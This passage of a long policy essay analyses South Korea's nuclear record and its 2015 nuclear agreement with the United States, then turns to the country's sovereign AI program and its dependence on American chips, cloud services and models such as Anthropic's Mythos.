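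Carlson's "no" on obstruction is generous. He means obstruction after the breaches came to light, which is accurate if counted from August 2004. But South Korea had denied or evaded the IAEA's questions for more than four years after the agency first asked about the plutonium in December 1999. Carlson also writes that when a state has intentionally left material undeclared, the Board should at first presume that the material was not for peaceful use, though the state can overcome that presumption by cooperating fully. He and Goldschmidt therefore disagree mainly about what later cooperation should achieve. Carlson thinks it can show that the breach was never serious enough to count as non-compliance, while Goldschmidt thinks it should only soften the consequences. Goldschmidt's rule is easier to apply consistently, and the Libyan case shows that it still allows leniency.

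The IAEA ended its inquiry with its safeguards statement for 2007, announcing that it had clarified all the issues and that South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It gave its reasons in an unpublished appendix. Goldschmidt wanted the Board to make a retroactive finding of non-compliance and send the papers to the Security Council for information.

### Iran in the same years

ElBaradei reported on Iran's secret nuclear work four days after he reported on South Korea's. The two cases looked alike in some ways:

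| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | Up to 77 percent, in 2000 | About 15 percent, in 2002 |
| Uranium used for it | 3.5 kilograms | 8 kilograms |
| Centrifuges | None reported | Enrichment to 2 percent, with a large plant under assembly |
| Board's finding of non-compliance | None | September 2005 |
| Report to the Security Council | None | February 2006 |

The journalist Gareth Porter makes the fullest case for favoritism, in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009). He argues that South Korea went unpunished while Iran faced an open-ended investigation, even though South Korea had done everything Iran had done by 2003, had lied about it too, and had enriched uranium to a level that only a weapons interest could explain. He cites a *Washington Post* report that South Korean officials threatened to work against ElBaradei's re-election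 if he disclosed the enrichment.

Porter overstates his case. Unlike South Korea's laboratory lasers, Iran's centrifuges could supply a bomb program, and South Korea had no known equivalent. The IAEA said in the report that it would investigate who had authorized the enrichment, though Porter writes that ElBaradei gave no hint of any need to find out. The Board was also lenient with Iran. It had a damning report by November 2003 but waited almost two years to make a finding, because Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment.

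American conduct only partly fits the charge. In September 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, a State Department spokesman said that Washington did not regard the experiments as weapons activities, and John Bolton, the undersecretary for arms control, promised that there would be no double standard. By Porter's own account, some American officials were ready to send South Korea to the Security Council to set a precedent for Iran. That reason disappeared when Iran reached a deal with the Europeans in mid-November, and Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the South Koreans that the United States would accept their explanation. This evidence suggests that Washington's aims for Iran mattered more than loyalty to an ally. Washington also had little left to demand of Seoul, which had already dismantled the lasers and opened its laboratories.

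Egypt, another American partner, had also failed to report nuclear material, and the Board made no finding of noncompliance against it in 2005. Goldschmidt suspects that the South Korean precedent helped Egypt. The two states that the Board reported to the Security Council in those years, Libya and Iran, were American adversaries, but they had also done far more, so these four cases cannot show whether the Board was responding to a state's relations with Washington or to the seriousness of its violations. The scale of Iran's program justified treating it more severely than South Korea, but it did not justify making no finding against South Korea at all, since even the finding against Libya had brought no penalty.

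## American consent under the 2015 agreement

In October 2010, six years after admitting its undeclared experiments, South Korea began negotiating with the United States to replace their 1970s nuclear agreement. It wanted permission to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. The new agreement took effect on 25 November 2015. It did not include that permission, which South Korea is still seeking in 2026, but it set out a procedure for the United States to grant it later.

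### Consent, case by case or in advance

A 1978 American law requires any new 123 agreement to bar the partner country from enriching or reprocessing material covered by the agreement without prior American consent. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), that material includes foreign uranium used in American-supplied reactors. The 1972 agreement with South Korea had mentioned only American fuel, and in 1975 American officials had to get Seoul to accept a broader interpretation.

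Agreements differ in when Washington decides whether to consent. Under case-by-case prior consent, the partner must ask each time, and Washington may refuse. With advance consent, Washington gives permission in the agreement itself, so the partner can invest in a plant without worrying that the next administration will refuse. A few partners have accepted an outright ban.

| Partner | Agreement | Enrichment and reprocessing |
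|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1988 | Advance consent to reprocess for the life of the agreement |
| South Korea | 2015 | Prior consent needed for both; advance consent only for less sensitive work |
| United Arab Emirates | 2009 | Banned; the United States may cancel the agreement if the Emirates break the promise |

World Nuclear News' *South Korea wins revisions to nuclear treaty with USA* describes the Emirates' terms. The Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015) reports that India and Euratom, the European nuclear community, have lifetime consent like Japan's, and South Korea wanted the same.

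### What Seoul wanted

South Korean officials gave practical reasons for wanting the technology. The country's storage for used fuel was filling up, according to the April 2015 news report *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal*. The country also bought all its enriched uranium abroad. It had begun exporting reactors too, winning a contract in the United Arab Emirates in 2009 for which Westinghouse supplied only some components. Its reactors contained American technology, so it needed American permission to export them.

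The storage argument was weak in the short run. The reprocessing method South Korea preferred was not ready for commercial use, and a plant would have taken many years to build, longer than new storage. The fuel argument has grown stronger since 2022, because Western sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine have made enriched uranium harder to secure. In August 2025 the foreign minister, Cho Hyun, said that South Korea had 26 reactors and was "buying and bringing in fuel for them every time" (Lee and Brunnstrom, *South Korea, US agree to discuss nuclear reprocessing, minister says*).

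Seoul had already complained in 1975 that it was not treated as well as Japan. In *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, a memoir-like paper, the South Korean negotiator Park Robyug (2025) recalls public pressure for equal treatment. He insists that this reflected not only pride but also a desire for recognition of his country's record. He does not discuss the experiments disclosed in 2004, which are part of that record.

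### Why Washington held back

American negotiators worried about North Korea. The North had repeatedly broken the 1992 joint declaration against enrichment and reprocessing, but Orta writes that Washington still wanted to preserve the declaration in case the North returned to talks. A South Korean enrichment or reprocessing plant would have made it awkward to demand that the North dismantle its own.

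Bob Corker, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also asked how concessions to South Korea and Iran would affect future talks with Saudi Arabia and Jordan. He raised the question at a hearing on 1 October 2015, published as the committee's *Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea* (2019).

The old agreement was due to expire in March 2014, and the two sides were still far apart, so Congress extended it for two years. A lapse would have stopped most nuclear trade between them and hurt both countries. The South Korean project in the Emirates, for example, was to include $2 billion in American components and services (Nikitin and Holt, *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2015). American suppliers thus depended partly on South Korea's reactor exports by 2014, whereas in 1975 Seoul had stood to lose reactor credits and Washington had risked some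 future sales.

### The argument over pyroprocessing

South Korea's preferred method, pyroprocessing, uses molten salt and electric current instead of acid. Operators first convert used fuel from oxide to metal, a stage called electro-reduction, which does not separate plutonium. They then place the metal in another bath of molten salt, where most of the uranium collects on one electrode. The plutonium comes out later, mixed with other heavy elements such as americium and curium, whereas conventional reprocessing yields plutonium on its own.

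South Korean officials argued that this mixture made pyroprocessing more resistant to proliferation. According to Park Robyug, President George W. Bush's administration had encouraged the research. By 2015, however, American officials classed pyroprocessing as a form of reprocessing.

The American classification is sounder. The extra elements give off heat and radiation, which would hinder a thief or a bomb designer. But a government that owned the plant could remove them with further chemical processing, starting from material much easier to handle than used fuel. Pyroprocessing therefore offers less protection against the state running the plant, which was Washington's concern, than against theft.

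Inspectors would also find a large plant hard to monitor. Used fuel from a light-water reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant treating 100 tonnes a year would handle about a tonne of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. Large conventional plants have the same problem, but inspectors have decades of experience with them and can sample the fuel after it has dissolved evenly in a tank, a step that pyroprocessing lacks.

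The Asan Institute's *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2013), written midway through the negotiations, describes the economic case for pyroprocessing as unproven and notes that Britain, Germany, the United States and others had given up on conventional reprocessing largely because of its cost. It was also unclear whether the IAEA could safeguard a large pyroprocessing plant. The two governments had begun a ten-year joint study of the technology in 2011, which let them postpone the argument.

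### What the agreement allows

The text sorts nuclear work by how close it comes to producing bomb material:

| Status | Activity |
|---|---|
| Allowed at once | Examining used fuel and separating medical or industrial isotopes at listed facilities; electro-reduction; sending used fuel abroad for reprocessing; re-exporting American equipment and fresh low-enriched fuel to about forty countries |
| Possible after talks in a joint commission and a further written agreement | Pyroprocessing; enrichment to less than 20 percent |
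| Withheld | Enrichment to 20 percent or more; any military use |

South Korea could, for example, send used fuel to Britain or France, but it would have to agree with Washington on the form in which the recovered material came back. In 2015 it had no plans to send any.

The commission includes an American deputy secretary of energy and a South Korean vice foreign minister, and has working groups on used fuel, fuel supply, exports and nuclear security. It can recommend consent but cannot give it. Countryman (2015), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman*, told the Senate that the American energy secretary would make the final judgment on whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The administration conceded in its assessment that this judgment was "subjective."

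For pyroprocessing, the two sides must also agree that it is technically and economically feasible, that inspectors would get early warning of any diversion, and that South Korea would not accumulate more of the separated mixture than it reasonably needed. A former American official told the Arms Control Association that the last condition was new. Washington did not "want to see another Japan happen," he said, meaning a country with far more separated plutonium than its reactors could use.

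Corker told the hearing that the agreement gave South Korea the ability to enrich up to 20 percent. It did not, because Seoul still needs a written agreement first. But he was right to take the figure seriously. Enrichment plants measure their effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, and leaving 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste, a plant needs about 193 units to make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium:

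| Enrichment level | Amount holding the same uranium-235 | Work needed | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 22.5 kg | 119 units | 62 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.5 kg | 172 units | 89 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 kg | 193 units | 100 percent |

A country with a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent has done nearly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade. The 20 percent limit would restrict what a South Korean plant could lawfully produce, but its machines could enrich uranium beyond that level.

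The agreement lasts twenty years, until November 2035, with one automatic extension of five years. American agreements usually run for at least thirty. A congressional analyst told the Arms Control Association that the South Koreans had insisted on the shorter term so that they could reopen the disputed points sooner. He also thought the text was "intended to allow each side to spin it positively."

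The 2015 agreement gives each government consent rights over the other's exports, which is why *Decoding the U.S.-South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kim 2015) describes it as an equal partnership. In practice, the American veto matters much more, because South Korea runs reactors on American designs and buys American fuel services, while the United States buys mainly components from South Korea.

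### Ten years without an answer

The joint study was due to finish in 2021, but by late 2025 Washington had not consented to either technology. Seoul caused some of the delay. Park Robyug writes that pyroprocessing research ran into difficulty, reportedly because one South Korean government decided to phase out nuclear power and research budgets were later cut. He adds that the laboratories still made steady progress and that the governments now need to work out how to use the results.

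President Trump wants to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. *Toward a Mutually Complementary Revision of the ROK-US Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Shim 2025) describes this as a "window of opportunity" because the weakened American nuclear industry could use South Korean help.

Trump and President Lee Jae Myung met in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, and their governments issued a joint fact sheet on 13 November. *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) quotes the fact sheet as saying that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This goes further than Countryman's 2015 testimony, in which he described only pathways toward "possible" decisions. But under the same sentence of the fact sheet, the support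 must be consistent with the existing agreement and is subject to American law, and both still allow Washington to refuse.

Connery, a former nuclear policy official at the National Security Council, writes in *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that the two weeks between the summit and the fact sheet may reflect trouble agreeing on the details. He adds that some South Koreans had taken the summit as a full endorsement.

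### Submarines on a separate track

In the same fact sheet, the United States approved South Korean nuclear-powered attack submarines. The 2015 agreement cannot cover them because it forbids any military use of American material. According to Just Security, the two governments would have to negotiate a new agreement and submit it to Congress with an explanation of how it meets nine nonproliferation conditions.

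In May 2026, Seoul announced a plan to build the submarines at home, launch the first in the mid-2030s and have it in service before 2040. They would carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, and a proposed law would ban the use of their fuel in nuclear weapons. Seoul hopes to buy the fuel from the United States, according to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park Ji-won, 2026).

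The submarines complicate the case for civil enrichment. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state may take nuclear material out of normal inspection while it powers a submarine, provided the state makes an arrangement with the IAEA. A country that both enriched uranium and ran nuclear submarines would have a lawful reason to hold enriched uranium that inspectors could not check in the usual way. Low-enriched fuel is less dangerous because it would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb.

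South Korean officials have tried to keep enrichment and reprocessing separate from the submarine plan. In June a foreign ministry spokesman said the talks on enrichment and reprocessing were "purely for civilian and commercial purposes." But Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks* also cited an earlier ministry statement linking the request for those rights to the submarine plan. If Seoul buys its submarine fuel from the United States, it does not need this link, which can only weaken its civilian case.

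### The talks of 2026

South Korea set up an interagency body that first met on 9 January 2026, but formal talks with the United States began only on 2 June. Allison Hooker, an undersecretary of state, led the American side in two days of talks in Seoul. The two governments agreed to review progress during the year and speed up further consultations. Park Ji-won lists three options under discussion: a full revision of the 2015 agreement, a partial amendment, or new rules for carrying it out. The United States could consent without a new treaty, since the existing one already provides for written permission.

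In *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'* ("Struggling 'Korea-US Nuclear Negotiations'"), Yoo (2026) reported that by 13 July the working-level talks were progressing much more slowly than expected, although everyone had known the subject was difficult.

A proposed American nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia gave Seoul a new argument for enrichment that month. Connery cites reports that the agreement omits a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and that it could lead to a "black box" enrichment plant, run by Americans, whose technology the Saudis could not see. Saudi Arabia has no commercial reactors and has resisted stronger inspections, whereas South Korea accepted such inspections under the Additional Protocol in 2004. If Congress allows the Saudi agreement, American negotiators will find it harder to tell Seoul that Congress would never accept South Korean enrichment.

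On 29 October 2026 an American official told reporters in Seoul that it was "almost mandatory" for South Korean companies to take part in the American nuclear expansion. In *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, Park Ji-won (2026) also reported that enrichment and reprocessing would need more discussion, and that a dispute over Coupang, an American-based online retailer, was widely thought to be slowing the talks. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reported that the official saw room for cooperation on both technologies but said "there are a lot of issues" still to work through. He gave no date for a decision.

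He also said the United States had invested about $3 billion in enrichment, partly to supply reactors abroad. In February 2025, South Korea's state-owned nuclear operator signed a ten-year contract with Centrus, an American enrichment company, and it has since discussed investing in Centrus's Ohio plant. These arrangements make South Korea's fuel supply more secure, but they also give Washington a commercial reason to prefer that South Korea buy American enrichment services rather than compete with them.

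### Public support for a bomb

The talks are taking place while most South Koreans favor nuclear weapons in polls such as the Asan Institute's 2024 survey. Four Democratic senators put support at "as many as 70 percent" in a letter to Trump of 30 January 2026, published by Senator Markey's office. They took the figure from an August 2024 newspaper article and did not say what question respondents had been asked.

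Respondents who favor a bomb in general may oppose it if the question mentions sanctions, the loss of American troops or a shutdown of the country's reactors. The 70 percent figure, though good evidence that South Koreans doubt American protection, is therefore poor evidence that they would accept those consequences to replace it.

The polls hurt Seoul's case in Congress. The senators cited them alongside the experiments disclosed in 2004, South Korea's ballistic missiles and President Yoon's remarks about nuclear weapons, and asked Trump to seek a ban like the Emirates' instead. They also recalled that Trump had suggested in 2016 that South Korea should develop nuclear weapons. Lee's government says it has no interest in doing so. But an enrichment plant would outlast his government, and a later president might be elected on a promise to build a bomb.

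Some South Koreans could draw the opposite conclusion, that Washington should allow enrichment because a country with nuclear latency would feel less need for actual weapons. This argument is risky for Seoul because it amounts to admitting that the civilian plant has military value. The American energy secretary would then find it hard to rule that consent did not significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

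Washington could reduce the demand for a bomb more directly by reassuring South Korea about its defense, but its recent signals have been mixed. The joint statement from the two countries' Nuclear Consultative Group meeting on 11 June 2026 reaffirmed the nuclear umbrella but left out an earlier warning that a North Korean nuclear attack would end the regime.

### Bargaining, with coercion in reserve

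The record since 2010 is best described as bargaining rather than coercion. The accounts of the negotiations over the 2015 agreement contain no American threat like the one in 1975 to withdraw the Kori-2 credits. Both sides made concessions, and both needed the trade to continue. South Korea won a short term for the agreement and easier exports in return for waiting on enrichment and pyroprocessing.

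Washington may not have needed to make a threat, however. In *우리나라 원자력 이용에 대한 제언*, a brief on American sanctions laws, Shim (2025) warns that these laws apply to allies too. If South Korea broke its nonproliferation commitments, the United States could end all nuclear cooperation and demand its fuel back, which would in effect shut down South Korean reactors. Shim was alarmed that people in the South Korean government had discussed supplying the country's own submarine fuel after the 2015 agreement ends. South Korean officials know the law and negotiate with it in mind, so coercion may play a part even without open threats.

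Under managed latency, the United States would let South Korea come closer to a bomb in controlled steps, under inspection. The 2015 agreement has the outline of such a policy, but so far Washington has allowed only the steps that do not produce bomb material. That would change if the promise in the fact sheet led to a plant that could produce it.

The type of enrichment plant would matter as much as American consent to it. A plant in South Korea that Americans ran, with its technology closed to South Koreans, could supply reactor fuel without teaching South Korean engineers how to enrich uranium. The senators asked Trump whether he was considering American-run facilities there. Such an offer would resemble the multinational reprocessing plant that Washington proposed in 1975. If Seoul wanted only a secure fuel supply, it should be willing to accept. If it refused, it might want the technology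 for exports, but American officials would have more reason to suspect that it wanted the ability to build nuclear weapons.

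## Sovereign AI in South Korea and its American inputs

South Korea depends on foreign suppliers for advanced AI, as it does for reactor fuel. Since 2025 its government has paid companies to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. Officials call the goal sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run or control without relying on foreign companies or governments. People use the term for three different aims.

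The cheapest option is to run foreign models inside the country. Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with enough chips can run a copy. The developer cannot switch the copy off, and the user's data stay in the country. But the country learns little about training models and has to wait for the developer's next release.

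A government can also pay its own companies to train models for national needs, such as public services in Korean or military systems that must not send data abroad. These models have to be good enough for their jobs, but they can lag well behind the best in the world.

The most ambitious aim of sovereign AI is to match the world's leading models. Only this aim resembles South Korea's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which Washington opposed in 1975. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them might alarm American officials, while a chatbot for Korean tax offices would not.

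Until late 2026, the South Korean government funded mainly national models, though it described them in terms used for frontier models. It has since added a separate, much more expensive project to build a frontier model.

### The national model competition

The science ministry launched its national project to develop AI foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, in June 2025. The project aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry chose five teams from 15 candidates and planned to eliminate all but two. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage led the five teams.

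In January 2026 it dropped NC AI for poor performance and Naver Cloud for breaking the rules on independence. Naver had used a vision encoder, which turns images into data a model can process, with weights from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, called retraining from scratch "the minimum condition for independence." The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule* reports that Naver replied it could swap in its own encoder at any time, and that some observers suspected an American component would have drawn less scrutiny.

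The rule makes sense if the aim is to have Korean engineers who can train every part of a model. It protects less against a foreign cutoff, because Alibaba cannot take back weights Naver has already downloaded, though it could change the license for later versions.

Motif Technologies, a startup, took one of the empty places, but the ministry eliminated it on 18 August. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the teams' scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one number:

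| Team | Model | Score, August 2026 | Ministry's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The ministry gave 40 of 100 points to benchmarks and 60 to the opinions of experts and users. Ryu said that Motif had done less well on usability and applicability (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected but was still out of the competition in October. Eliminating the model with the best independent score was defensible if the ministry wanted useful national models, but odd for a country trying to match the frontier.

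The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world, so the leading model must have scored at least 47. The three surviving models scored 79, 74 and 66 percent of that, well short of the 95 percent target, and the true gap was probably wider. These percentages are a rough guide, since a model with 10 percent more points is not necessarily 10 percent more capable.

### The frontier project

In October 2026 Ryu announced a second project, in which the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train models, and 800 billion won would go to training data (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government would take shares, perhaps in a new company that pools the country's leading developers, and the participants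 would have to match its investment.

According to Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, the ministry will choose participants for the frontier project through a new contest, open to more than the two finalists of the existing competition. The existing competition will continue, with more emphasis on particular industries. Its finalists, due to be chosen in February 2027, can join the frontier project or keep developing their own models for industry.

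Officials say they changed their plans because of Claude Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly that South Korea needed a frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, also quotes the law professor Choi Kyoung-jin, who said the older project was also meant to produce a frontier model, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." Choi wants the government to say what it aims to achieve and by when.

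The government's descriptions of its goal vary. President Lee Jae Myung told parliament on 2 November that the aim was "world-leading performance for our own AI model, a national strategic asset," according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. Nam describes the goal as competing with the leading Chinese open-source models, which is easier than matching the best American ones. South Korea's declared goal is therefore the frontier, though its working target is somewhat lower. The country is pursuing its AI program in public, whereas Park pursued Project 890 in secret.

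The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It gives the science ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Three items in the ministry's September proposal add up to about the same amount, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* ("Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year", 2026): 3.85 trillion for the Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion for about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data, and 25 billion for a talent program. The Assembly therefore seems to have kept almost all the money for the frontier project.

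More funding may come from the National Growth Fund, which totals 150 trillion won of state and private money. The fund plans to put over 10 trillion won into "AI-related sectors" in 2027, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors* counts batteries and biotechnology among these, so the total gives little indication of how much would go to AI models.

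In the second half of 2026 the ministry provided about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, apparently to each team. The frontier project would have ten times as many GPUs, of a newer generation. Choi Ho (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* ("Government to Supply 10,000 of the Latest GPUs"), puts a Vera Rubin chip at 35 quadrillion operations a second. That figure is for very coarse 4-bit arithmetic. At 8-bit precision the chip performs about half as many operations, roughly nine times the rate of Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024.

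On that basis, 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would provide about as much computing power as 90,000 H100s. The American developer xAI was running about 100,000 H100s in a single cluster in 2024. If the chips arrive on time, South Korea's national project would have roughly the computing power in 2027 that xAI had three years earlier. Matching funds from the participants could increase this, but American developers have also expanded since 2024 and are buying the same new chips.

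### AI chips and the export rules for allies

Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can restrict their export by issuing a public rule or by privately "informing" a company that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, often before publishing a broader rule. A letter could stop Nvidia's shipments to a South Korean buyer the day Nvidia received it.

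In January 2025, President Joe Biden's outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licensing of advanced AI chips to almost the whole world, but gave eighteen close partners, including South Korea, access with few restrictions. It also put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, before most of the rule took effect, President Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation." *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

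With this change, South Korea lost a written commitment to treat it as a close partner. It seemed to lose little else, because the strictest limits had applied to other countries. The older chip controls mainly targeted China and did not stop Nvidia from selling to South Korea, but South Korea's access now depended on whatever policy the United States had at the time.

Washington also has power over South Korean companies through their factories in China. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the standing permission that let Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, bring American equipment into those factories. It later gave them licenses that require American approval every year instead.

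A chip embargo would hurt South Korea slowly, because installed GPUs can run for years, even without Nvidia's updates and spare parts, whereas a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. As with the Kori-2 credits in 1975, the United States would be threatening to withhold something South Korea had not yet received. A ministry using a Korean chatbot could manage with old chips for some time, but a frontier AI project would begin to fall behind as soon as its rivals installed newer ones.

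The best substitutes for Nvidia's chips, from AMD and Google, are also American. China's Huawei makes AI chips, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using them could breach American export controls. Upstage works with FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip designer whose current products are built to run trained models, not to train large ones. South Korea could therefore run its national models without Nvidia much more easily than it could train a frontier model without it.

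### Design software

A South Korean replacement for Nvidia would still depend on foreign software. Engineers lay out and check the billions of transistors on a chip with programs that come mainly from Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but has its headquarters in the United States. In May 2025 the Commerce Department sent the three companies letters restricting sales to China, then lifted the restrictions about five weeks later.

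Such a letter would not affect the frontier project at first, since the project is buying finished chips. Designers could also keep using installed software until their licenses ran out. The letter would harm the next generation of Korean chips, including memory, because new manufacturing processes require software updates. Chinese companies sell alternatives, but these are weaker for the most advanced designs.

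### Access to leading American models

In June 2026 South Korea saw how quickly it could lose access to an American AI model. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 organizations in fifteen countries so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The organizations included Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스' 수출 통제… '소버린 AI' 중요성 더 커졌다* ("US Export Controls on Anthropic's Mythos Make Sovereign AI More Important") by Jang Jin-bok and Kwak So-young (2026).

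Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards for general use. The government was worried about a reported way to bypass those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

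On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert records. The South Korean organizations had not yet made much use of Mythos, so they lost little in those eighteen days.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, it cited the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide ban before. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not. An American customer with employees in Canada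 sued, but Anthropic had complied within hours, before any court could have acted.

Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, said that South Korea should cooperate with foreign companies but have its own capability for emergencies. Sung Kim, the chief executive of Upstage, told reporters that countries controlling the technology could cut off access at any time, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. Kim was competing for government support and so had an interest in saying this, but the order had just proved his point. The order probably strengthened the case for the frontier project, but Ryu and Bae have mostly cited what Mythos could do, an argument they would have had without the ban.

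Substitutes are plentiful for ordinary work. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, and *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), a column in The Dong-A Ilbo, recommends that businesses prepare their software to switch between suppliers. Switching between American companies does not help if Washington restricts them all, but open-weight models would still help because a South Korean company can keep running a copy it has already downloaded.

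The strongest of these come from China, but security agencies may not trust a Chinese model, and the national project's rules exclude borrowed weights. The French company Mistral also publishes open-weight models. But in August the ministry called Motif 3 the highest-performing model from outside the United States and China, so on this index a European model would have been no improvement on South Korea's best. None of these would fully replace a leading American model for tasks that need the highest capability, such as finding flaws before an attacker does.

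### Cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to many South Korean businesses. They could block an account within hours, while a large customer might need months to move its systems elsewhere. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could order them to block customers in an allied country. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that some members think the department lacks that power now, but the department may not need the bill if the reasoning of the June letter stands.

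The government has largely protected its own AI projects from an American cloud ban by placing their chips with South Korean companies. In June 2026 the science ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice to install and run another 10,000 advanced GPUs, for which it had budgeted 2 trillion won. A ban would be much more disruptive for companies that use AI than for those training the national models.

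### Talent

Researchers are harder to embargo than chips, but the United States can refuse them visas. Its "deemed export" rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until the department exempted them two weeks later. A South Korean researcher at an American laboratory could therefore suddenly lose access to the model they were helping to build.

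But Washington cannot easily stop that researcher from going home, and shutting foreigners out of their work would give them a reason to leave. Seoul's harder problem is attracting such researchers. In September it proposed 25 billion won for the talent program, less than 1 percent of the sum for Vera Rubin chips, though participating companies will presumably pay most of the salaries. Training new specialists at home would take years.

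### What South Korea could withhold

Nvidia's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung are two of the world's three biggest memory makers. The third, Micron, is American but could not quickly replace their supply, because a new memory factory takes years to build. If the South Korean companies stopped deliveries, Nvidia would soon have to cut production, and American AI developers would be short of chips.

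After the June order, some South Koreans wanted to use this position as bargaining power, as Nam Hyun-woo (2026) reports in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. The Dong-A Ilbo's columnist pointed to the Netherlands, which has a say in export controls because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But being indispensable did not enable the Dutch to refuse American demands. Under American pressure, their government has kept ASML from selling those machines to China, at a cost to the company.

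SK hynix and Samsung would also have trouble using their leverage. They are private companies that would lose enormous sales if they imposed an embargo, and their factories rely on American equipment and design software. An embargo would delay the Vera Rubin chips that South Korea wants for itself.

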